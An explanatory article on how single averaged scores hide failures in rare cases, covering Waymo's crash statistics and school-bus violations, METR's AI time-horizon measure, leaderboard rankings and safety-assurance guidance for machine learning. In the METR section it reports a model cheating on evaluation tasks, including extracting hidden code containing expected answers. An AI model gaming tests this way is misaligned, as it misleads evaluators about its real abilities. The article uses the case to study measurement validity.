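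In *Rise of the machines*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, has since made its own comparison of about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas between 2021 and 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It left out motorways because they were then outside Waymo's operational design domain (the stated conditions under which a system is meant to operate).

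Crash reports were harder to match because federal rules required Waymo to report even trivial contact, whereas around half of all crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers therefore read each incident description and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes.

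| | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Waymo's crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent than human drivers'. The Austin figure is based on too few crashes to mean much, since Waymo had two there and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance.

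The overall figure of 68% pools four cities, and Waymo's miles are split among them differently from human drivers' miles. If we weight each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there, human drivers would have had about 192 crashes over the same distance. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer, so the mix of cities explains almost none of its advantage.

The mix of roads within each city could explain more of the difference. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymo did more of its driving on slow streets, but nobody could correct for that without knowing the miles driven at each speed limit. The injury comparison also favours Waymo because 31 of the 64 cars were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt.

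Even so, different methods lead to similar results. Waymo now reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% (841) fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes, or 0.68 per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.8. Both rates are about 2.5 times as high as those of Teoh and colleagues, but the ratio of Waymo's rate to the benchmark is almost the same. The rates probably differ partly because Waymo's studies add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human count, while Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from Waymo's count.

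Insurance claims avoid the problem with police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, in a comparison calibrated to the postcodes where Waymo operated. The reduction was still 90% against drivers of recent models with modern safety features, so the age of the human drivers' cars explains little of the difference.

None of this shows how the cars would do elsewhere. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. On those roads, though, there is good evidence for a large reduction in injury crashes per mile.

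### The school-bus incidents

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped at such a bus and then drove around its front, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), gives the fleet's mileage as about two million miles a week and describes the likelihood of earlier similar incidents as high.

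Austin's school district then looked through its own footage. It had put cameras on all its buses in 2016, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The cameras had caught Waymo cars illegally passing buses 19 times between 19 August and 14 November. None of the bus drivers had reported these incidents, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

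Waymo gave its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long been designed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on to get out of its way.

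Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of no collisions related to the fault but linked 12 traffic tickets to it, all between 25 September and 14 November.

Austin alone had recorded 19 incidents by mid-November. The fault may not explain every incident. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine between May 2025 and late January 2026, a period that began well before the August release.

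### Whether the fix worked

The earliest evidence that the fix didn't work was weak. According to Quartz, Austin's school district complained that five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. But the last of the 19 happened by 14 November, and Waymo didn't finish installing the update until the 17th, so some of the cars in those five incidents may still have had the old software.

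School Transportation News reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that Austin's count of these violations had reached 24 by mid-January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened its own inquiry that month.

The NTSB described one case in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up children in Austin. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

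The car had correctly stopped, so this failure differed from the one Waymo described in the recall. A software test of only the car's own decisions would have missed it, because the human assistant made the error.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether Waymo's recall remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has closed its earlier investigation in favour of this one and treated the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The NTSB's inquiry is still open.

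The fix didn't end the incidents, but it may have made them less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, or 18 million miles at two million miles a week. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. Even if those six months had twice as many incidents as the nine weeks, the rate per mile would have fallen by almost two-thirds. We can't tell whether the rate fell, because the counts aren't public and some of the earlier incidents may have happened before those nine weeks.

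Waymo says it has "received no citations since March 2026", in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car usually gets a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Phil Koopman argues that the recorded cases are probably a small fraction of the total, because many other places have no cameras on their buses.

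### Why the crash rate can't show the problem

Stopped school buses are a scenario class with very little weight in an average over miles. In January 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If there were 3,000 a week, each covering 100 metres of road, they would make up less than 0.01% of two million miles.

Their small share of miles is only part of the reason. A car that illegally passes a bus usually hits nobody, and the crash rate counts only crashes. The injury-crash rate can be written as

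R = R₀ + e × v × q

where R₀ is the rate of all other injury crashes, e is the number of encounters per million miles, v is the share of encounters in which the car passes illegally, and q is the chance that an illegal pass injures someone.

With 3,000 encounters in two million miles, e is 1,500 per million miles. The table assumes that one illegal pass in 10,000 injures somebody. It starts from Waymo's reported injury-crash rate and shows how that rate would change if its cars failed to stop for more of the school buses.

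| Stopped buses passed illegally | Added injury crashes per million miles | Total | Reduction against human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.68 | 82% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00015 | 0.68 | 82% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.015 | 0.70 | 82% |
| All | 0.15 | 0.83 | 78% |

On these assumptions, a fleet that never stopped for a school bus would still have 78% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The chance of an injury is a guess, but it would have to be many times higher for one violation in ten to change the overall figure noticeably.

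In the real data, the known illegal passes have added nothing to the crash rate, because none of them caused a collision. The rate does include a crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo hit a child who had run into the road near a school, causing minor injuries. The car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. Waymo estimates from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A crash rate can therefore include an event that the car handled fairly well and leave out dozens of violations that happened to cause no harm.

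Pooling also mixes software versions. Waymo's latest figures cover 270 million miles, of which 18 million, or about 7%, were driven while the faulty release was in wide use. Miles driven on earlier and later versions would dilute the effect of even a serious fault in one version.

The low crash rate is still the right evidence on whether replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars would reduce injuries overall. Austin's school district had a narrower request. It asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused. To judge that request, the district needed to know how often Waymo's cars fail to stop for a school bus, and how often the human drivers who would replace them fail to stop.

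### Violations per encounter

The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on what the violations are divided by. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo as saying that its performance around school buses is "superior to human drivers" and that human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 violations a year. Waymo's total was about two dozen, but Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars.

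An opinion article in School Transportation News used violations per vehicle instead. Waymo had 25 violations among just over 100 cars, or about one for every four, compared with one for every 263 other vehicles. Waymo's rate was about 65 times as high.

But a taxi is on the road much more of the day than a private car. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and an estimated 2,000 vehicles imply about 1,000 miles per car per week. If an ordinary car covers 250 miles a week, the gap shrinks from 65 times per vehicle to about 16 times per mile. Even that comparison isn't fair, because taxis may drive more than other cars at the times and on the streets where buses stop.

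The figure that would answer the question is

violation rate = illegal passes / encounters in which the law required the car to stop

The 1.5 violations a week that the district reported would be one in 200 encounters if Waymo's cars in Austin met 300 stopped buses a week, and one in 2,000 if they met 3,000. Dividing Austin's violations by Waymo's nationwide encounters would understate the rate, because the total would include encounters in places where nobody was recording violations.

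In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, and for the date, location and software version of each incident (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). To calculate the violation rate before and after the fix, investigators would also need the encounters broken down by date and software version.

The cars' own records might not be enough. If a car fails to recognise a school bus, its software may log neither an encounter nor a violation, so both counts would omit the worst failures. Cameras on the buses provide an independent check, and they record human drivers in the same way, which makes the violation counts comparable. To calculate a rate for human drivers, the district would also need to count the vehicles that stopped.

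The rate per encounter is still an average, so it can hide differences between kinds of encounter. The Atlanta car approached its bus from a side street, while the Austin car in the NTSB's report met an oncoming one on a four-lane road. Investigators would need separate rates for such cases, and for encounters with and without a remote assistant.

Encounters with stopped school buses, unlike crashes with school children, are common enough to test a claim about the violation rate fairly quickly. If a fleet has no violations in n independent encounters, we can be 95% confident that its violation rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 encounters without a violation, or ten weeks at 3,000 a week. But the count would have to restart after any software release that could affect how the cars behave around buses, since the August 2025 release introduced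 the fault in an update about predicting other road users.

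## Language models: one score over many kinds of task

A language model generates text in response to a prompt. Customers may use the same model to write software, summarise contracts and translate letters, but people often compare models by a single score. One of the best-known scores is the time horizon calculated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Like crashes per mile, the time horizon combines very different cases, so a model's result depends partly on which tasks are in the set.

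### How METR fits one curve to mixed tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR pays experts to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the task's length. The model then attempts each task six separate times, using software tools.

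For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length, t. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the predicted success rate is 50% for 8-hour tasks, 80% for 2-hour tasks and 99% for 5-minute tasks. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort it.

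A 50% success rate at a given task length can combine tasks the model always completes with tasks it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length affects which of these tasks it can do, and the horizon doesn't show what that is.

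The kind of task can account for the whole relation between length and success. Suppose a model completes 90% of routine tasks and 30% of research tasks, whatever their length. If the long tasks in the test are mostly research and the short ones mostly routine, the model will succeed less often on long tasks even though length itself has no effect.

| | Routine tasks | Research tasks | All tasks |
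|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% (90% of tasks) | 30% (10% of tasks) | 84% |
| Long | 90% (10% of tasks) | 30% (90% of tasks) | 36% |

A curve fitted to the last column would show success falling steeply as tasks get longer. A customer with long routine tasks would then expect the model to fail most of them, although it would complete 90%.

In METR's data, difficulty does not rise evenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, replacing METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.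 One reason could be that the kind of task changes between 2 and 30 minutes.

### Too few long tasks

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks because only 5 of the 228 take a person that long. A model's horizon in that range can depend on how evaluators score a few runs. METR (2026) found this in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

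| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | |

The way evaluators score cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model makes 30 attempts at 16-hour tasks, solving 12 honestly, cheating on 10 and failing 8. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 73% if cheating counts as success. With the slope β fixed at 1, curves through these points have horizons of about 11, 24 and 44 hours. In a real fit the slope changes too, which can spread the horizons much further apart.

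Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model does the task as asked, but it may understate what the model could do, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

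Too few long tasks can also put two models in the wrong order. Testing both on the same tasks rules out a reversal in their averages, but not in horizons read from fitted curves. Suppose a test contains only 1-hour and 4-hour tasks:

| | 1-hour tasks | 4-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 72% | 7.7 hours |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 35 hours |

Model A is better at both task lengths, but its horizon is less than a quarter of Model B's. Model A's success rate falls faster between 1 hour and 4 hours, and the curve extends that decline beyond the longest task in the test. With only two task lengths, this reversal can't happen if both models' horizons lie between them. Tasks longer than the models' horizons therefore matter, even though the models will fail most of them.

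METR has since added longer tasks, in an update published in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

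### Horizons in other kinds of work

The horizon describes software and research tasks that a computer can score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths differed. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Much of the data was less robust than METR's own, so the comparison is better evidence of large differences than of any exact ratio.

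Even within software, automatic scoring favours the models. METR found that they did worse on messier tasks and that their results dropped substantially when evaluators judged the work as a whole. In its November update, METR tested judgement more directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

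OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, estimates how often AI agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Its figures show how much that rate can vary with the kind of work.

| Task | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| All tasks of 2 to 4 hours (October) | 46% |
| All tasks of 4 to 8 hours (October) | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
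| Writing code for running models in use | 25% |

Success differed by 11 percentage points between the two task lengths and by 54 points between the easiest and hardest of these kinds of work. Length may explain part of the 54 points, because monitoring tasks could be shorter. But the overall figure is an unreliable guide for a team, because success depends on the team's mix of tasks. Agents would complete 68% of the tasks if 80% were monitoring and 20% were writing this code, but 36% if those shares were swapped.

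In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such internal data contradict METR's chart, because AI agents in real work can handle only much shorter tasks than the chart suggests. This is a good objection to using METR's horizon to forecast office work, but it isn't evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. METR's tasks are self-contained, and their lengths reflect how long a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, takes to do them. An employee who already knows the project may need far less time for the same work, so a "four-hour task" can mean different things in the two sets of data.

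### Rankings that depend on the mix of questions

A customer choosing between models may care only about which is better, but that can also depend on the mix of tasks. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) compared two small language models on a benchmark that tests whether models follow formatting instructions. It divided the questions into three equal groups by how well a set of models had done on them, and left out the hardest group because open-source models did so badly on it.

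| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7b | 88% | 36% | 62.0% |
| Mistral 7b | 80% | 45% | 62.5% |

Mistral is slightly ahead on an equal mix, but Llama is ahead if more than about 53% of the questions are easy. Llama is better on the easy questions and Mistral on the rest, so the choice of questions determines which model scores higher overall. This isn't a Simpson's reversal, because both models answered the same questions. Binette and Reiter cite other work in which rankings changed when researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

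A true Simpson's reversal is possible on leaderboards built from users' votes, such as Chatbot Arena. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Both models in a vote answer the same prompt, but different pairs may receive different prompts.

Leaderboards can turn such votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model,

P(i beats j) = 1 / [1 + exp(s_j − s_i)]

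where s_i and s_j are the two models' scores. This adjusts for the strength of the opponents, so a model gains more from beating a strong rival than a weak one. It doesn't adjust for the prompts. Suppose that Models A and B each face the same third model but never each other:

| | Coding: wins | Conversation: wins | All votes: wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45% (80% of its votes) | 70% (20% of its votes) | 50% |
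| Model B | 40% (20% of its votes) | 65% (80% of its votes) | 60% |

Model A does better than model B on both kinds of prompt, but the Bradley–Terry model gives B the higher score because A's users mostly asked about code.

Assigning models to prompts at random prevents this, as long as the models being compared are on the leaderboard at the same time. If a model is added after many programmers have joined the site, its prompts will differ from those given to older models. The operator can instead calculate a win rate for each category and give the categories the same weights for every model. With equal weights, A's win rate is 57.5% and B's is 52.5%. The same approach works for languages, but only if the leaderboard has enough votes in each one.

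An operator can also add to the formula a term for the difference in length between the two answers. This removes an advantage a model gets merely because voters like long answers. But if one answer is longer because it covers something the other left out, the adjustment also removes credit the model earned.

### What the score is meant to estimate

Binette and Reiter argue that evaluators should define the estimand before they choose a test. Their framework, adapted from clinical trial guidelines, requires evaluators to state the population of cases, how they collect and handle the data, the metric, and how they combine the results. The three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differ because each is calculated with a different rule for handling cheating, so they measure different quantities from the same runs.

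They use the term "rank reversal" for any test that puts two models in the wrong order for the chosen estimand. If φ is the true performance and φ̂ the estimate, the probability of a rank reversal between models A and B is

P(rank{φ̂(A), φ̂(B)} ≠ rank{φ(A), φ(B)})

The probability of picking the worse model can be high even when the error estimates are right on average. In one experiment, Binette and Reiter predicted house prices in 20,640 small areas of California. They repeatedly drew 2,000 areas, fitted a linear model and a decision tree, and compared the two by leave-one-out cross-validation. Over all the areas, the linear model's typical error was about $200,000 and the tree's about $74,000. The cross-validation estimates were almost exactly right on average, but cross-validation picked the worse model in about 75% of the draws.

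The cause was a few areas with extreme values, such as very high average occupancy. For some of them, the linear model predicted prices of minus several million dollars. Many samples contained none of these areas, so the linear model looked good in them. The occasional sample with one presumably produced an enormous estimate, which would explain why the average came out right. Binette and Reiter point out that a confidence interval calculated from the training data alone would not help, even one from the nested cross-validation of Bates and colleagues. Comparing the sample with the features of all 20,640 areas would show that the extreme areas were missing.

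In another experiment, a program had to group 400 photographs of 40 people by identity. When the evaluator scored two versions of the program on the photographs of only 10 people, the worse version scored higher 66% of the time. The sample had 10 non-matching pairs of photographs for every matching pair, compared with 43 in the full set, so there were far fewer chances to mistake one person for another. This inflated the measured precision, most of all for the version that made this mistake more often.

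### Accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy beyond it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy over a wider population of tasks. The two estimates can be equal but have very different margins of error.

Suppose a benchmark has n tasks and a model makes m attempts at each, and let p_i be its chance of success on task i. If the estimand is accuracy on these particular tasks, the only uncertainty comes from the model's varying results on the same task, and the variance is

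average of p_i(1 − p_i) / nm

If the tasks are a random sample from a wider population, there is also uncertainty about which tasks happened to be drawn:

Var(p_i) / n + average of p_i(1 − p_i) / nm

GPT-5's results on tasks of about two hours show how large the difference can be. Suppose there are 30 such tasks with six attempts each, and the chance of success is 100% on ten tasks, 50% on ten and 0% on ten. The estimated success rate is 50% for both these 30 tasks and the population, but its standard error is about 2 percentage points for the 30 tasks and about 8 points for the population. With 100 attempts per task, the standard error would fall to 0.5 points for the 30 tasks but only to about 7.5 points for the population.

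Running a model many times therefore makes a benchmark score look precise without showing much about other tasks. Even the 8 points are correct only if the 30 tasks are a random sample of the work the customer has in mind, and benchmark tasks rarely are. METR, for example, chose tasks that a computer can score.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Many language models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and longer reasoning generally improves their results. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for kinds of task where it worsens them. In one, the model read about two objects, such as an apple and an orange, and had to say how many there were. The researchers put irrelevant statements about probability between the description and the question. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100%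 to between 85% and 90%. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%.

The models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so testing on those alone would not have revealed the problem. The effect also depended on the model. When the irrelevant material was computer code and the researchers set the amount of reasoning, OpenAI's o3 became more accurate with longer reasoning, while Claude Opus 4 became less accurate.

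Models tend to write more about harder questions, so in a simple comparison of long and short answers, accuracy could fall with length even if extra reasoning always helped. In the experiment that produced DeepSeek R1's result, Gema and colleagues therefore took five answers to each question and ranked them by length. They then compared the shortest answers to all the questions with the second shortest, and so on, so that every group contained the same questions.

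In another task, models predicted grades from several features, some of which were misleading. Without examples, some models shifted from sensible assumptions towards the misleading features as they reasoned for longer. A few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot examples) largely corrected this. With these examples, longer reasoning made little difference for eight of the nine models when the researchers set the amount of reasoning.

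Few-shot examples can mislead a model if they come from a different group than the question. Suppose that marks rise by 5 for each hour of study within each of two schools. Pupils at the first school study for 1, 2 or 3 hours and get 75, 80 or 85. Pupils at the second school study for 6, 7 or 8 hours but get 50, 55 or 60 because their exam is harder. A straight line fitted to all six pupils falls by about 4 marks per hour, so a model given these examples without the schools' names could conclude that studying lowers marks. A model given only the first school's pupils would learn the right trend but predict 105 for the pupil at the second school who studied for 7 hours and got 55. Longer reasoning can't correct either error if the prompt contains nothing about the schools.

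### What a single score is good for

A single score lets researchers compare many models over several years, and some errors cancel in such comparisons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions behind METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the ratio between any two is still correct.

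An error that grows with the length of the task would not cancel. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, but could not test this without more data. Changing the set of tasks also shifted the horizons when METR re-estimated 14 models in January 2026, though generally within their earlier confidence intervals.

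A single score is also less noisy than its parts. Dividing METR's 228 tasks by three fields and six ranges of length would give 18 classes of about 13 tasks each. If a model's results varied as much as in the example with 30 tasks, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points for all the tasks and 12 points for one class. Differences between classes would also appear by chance. If an evaluator compared two equally good models in all 18 classes, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 60%.

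More tasks would reduce the noise, but long ones are expensive. Suppose an evaluator wanted 100 tasks in one class, each 16 hours long, and paid three experts to complete each one. That would take 4,800 hours, or more than two years for one full-time employee, before any model attempted the tasks.

Someone choosing a single model has to combine the scores from different classes, unless one model is best in every class. Binette and Reiter argue that no way of combining the scores is uniquely correct, and that the evaluator should make the weights clear. METR publishes its raw data along with the horizons, so others can weight the tasks differently. Fithian recommends reading the horizons together with plots that show how well human time predicts difficulty for AI.

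## Safety assurance guidance: what test evidence must show

A single score is weak evidence that a car, an aircraft or a medical device is safe, though it can help someone choose a language model. Engineers usually argue for safety in an assurance case (or safety case), which uses test results and other evidence to show that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Current guidance generally calls for tests that cover the range of operating conditions, but not for a separate pass mark in each scenario class. A pass mark for every class would prevent good results in some classes from hiding poor results in others, but proving that a system meets them all can take hundreds of thousands of tests.

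### From test results to a safety claim

AMLAS is the University of York's process for building the assurance case for a machine-learning component. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* gives detecting wildfires from satellites and treating sepsis as example uses. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a component that detects pedestrians for automatic emergency braking. The full process produces 34 items of evidence, including requirements, datasets and test results.

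Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through the method for a camera system that has to recognise stop signs. They start from the hazard, a car that fails to stop, and derive requirements that tests can check:

1. The detector must find any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of video frames within 80 metres of the sign.
2. Its mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and errors in location, must be at least 0.90.
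3. It must reach that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and obstruction of the view.

Testers then run the detector on verification data that its developers have never seen. In addition to a score above 0.90, the assurance case must show that the test data are sufficient for the intended conditions, that the test equipment resembles the equipment in the car, and that the testers worked independently of the developers.

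Even a test of the first requirement can hide a dangerous fault if its results are averaged over all frames. Suppose a test includes 1,000 stop signs, each visible in 40 frames. One detector misses 50 of the signs in all 40 frames, and another misses two frames of every sign. Both are right in 95% of the 40,000 frames. But a car with the first detector would drive past 50 stop signs, while a car with the second would probably stop at all of them. The word "any" in the requirement suggests that Paterson and colleagues want 95% for each sign, which the first detector would fail to achieve.

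The problem is larger when the evidence is "99% accurate on the test set" and the claim is "safe throughout the operational design domain". A model could fail on every case in a class that makes up 1% of the test set and still be 99% accurate, and a class with no test cases has no effect on accuracy. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) cites a model for detecting acute kidney failure for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. If the test data had the same mix, the model could have an overall error rate of 1% and an error rate of almost 16% for women.

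Accuracy also gives every error the same weight, however harmful it is. In an example from the AMLAS guidance, misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is much more dangerous than misreading it as 30 mph. The 99% may not describe average conditions in use either, because Paterson and colleagues expect verification data to over-represent difficult cases. Including more of these cases makes faults easier to find, but the average then depends on how many the testers chose.

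### What current guidance requires

AMLAS comes close to requiring results by scenario class. Its verification evidence "shall clearly demonstrate coverage with respect to the dimensions of variability, and combinations thereof". Developers must therefore test across these conditions, but the coverage rule doesn't set how well the system must perform in each. They must also verify every safety requirement, so a requirement specific to low sun needs a result for low sun, although a pooled result could satisfy a requirement covering all lighting conditions together.

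The third stop-sign requirement could mean a score of 0.90 overall or in each condition. Paterson and colleagues seem to intend something closer to the stricter meaning, because they check the score as each condition varies. For fog, they propose finding the density at which the score falls below 0.90 and comparing it with the densest fog the car is expected to encounter.

Other guidance from the University of York is more explicit about scenarios. The university's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* calls for evidence "regarding all defined operating scenarios in the defined operating environment". *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers whole systems instead of single components. Its first version already had a step for defining and validating the operating scenarios.

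The international standard ISO 21448 covers road-vehicle hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) reports that the standard requires "quantitative acceptance criteria and related validation targets for each safety goal". A goal such as not hitting pedestrians may span several classes of conditions, so results for each goal do not necessarily include a result for each class.

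Burton's mathematical version of an acceptance criterion is in fact a weighted average. If p_g is now class g's share of the operational design domain and R_g is the failure rate in that class, the criterion amounts to

1 − Σ p_g R_g ≥ AC

where AC is the lowest acceptable probability that the system behaves as required. A system can meet this criterion and still fail often in a rare class. Burton doesn't consider a measured failure rate sufficient by itself, partly because nobody can know the shares p_g exactly for a task like automated driving. He recommends choosing tests that cover the relevant classes of input, and adds that a safety requirement can limit successive errors or demand an equal spread of errors across classes.

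ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, was still in preparation when Burton wrote. He proposed that the specification refer to conditions for an effective safety argument, because existing work on assurance cases had not set detailed criteria for the evidence. ISO published it in 2024.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on AI in March 2024. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report by outside contractors, examines how developers could meet the paper's objectives, including "completeness and representativeness" of the data and stable performance when inputs change. These two objectives make it more likely that rare conditions appear in the tests, but neither requires a separate result for each scenario class.

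The contractors found even completeness hard to measure. They identified more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and none of the tools they tried could isolate even a few of them. One of their own targets was that a speech recogniser for air traffic control should have a word error rate of 10% "regardless of the noise, accents, and speech rates". The word "regardless" matters because a recogniser could average 10% and still miss the target for less familiar accents. For example, if 90% of the words came from speakers with familiar accents and had an error rate of 8%, while the rest had an error rate of 28%, the overall rate would be 10%.

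### The National Academies proposal

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes an approach that bases both training and testing on scenarios. Developers divide the operational domain into an exhaustive catalogue of scenarios, require lower error rates where errors would do more harm, and verify "the required performance in each scenario". This is meant to stop training from neglecting rare scenarios.

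The report's research agenda proposes new benchmark datasets that would divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Researchers would try to train a system whose risk stays below a tolerable level across a whole range of scenario distributions. The National Academies propose this to advance research, not as a rule for certifying products, but a developer could use the same risk condition in an assurance case.

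We can write the condition as a bound. Let q_g be class g's share of use, h_g the harm of an error there, and τ the tolerable risk. If Q is the set of mixes that the system might meet, the system must satisfy

max_q Σ q_g h_g R_g ≤ τ

where the maximum is over all mixes q in Q. For any one mix, the sum is an average error weighted by harm. Taking the maximum means that the system must be acceptable even under the least favourable mix.

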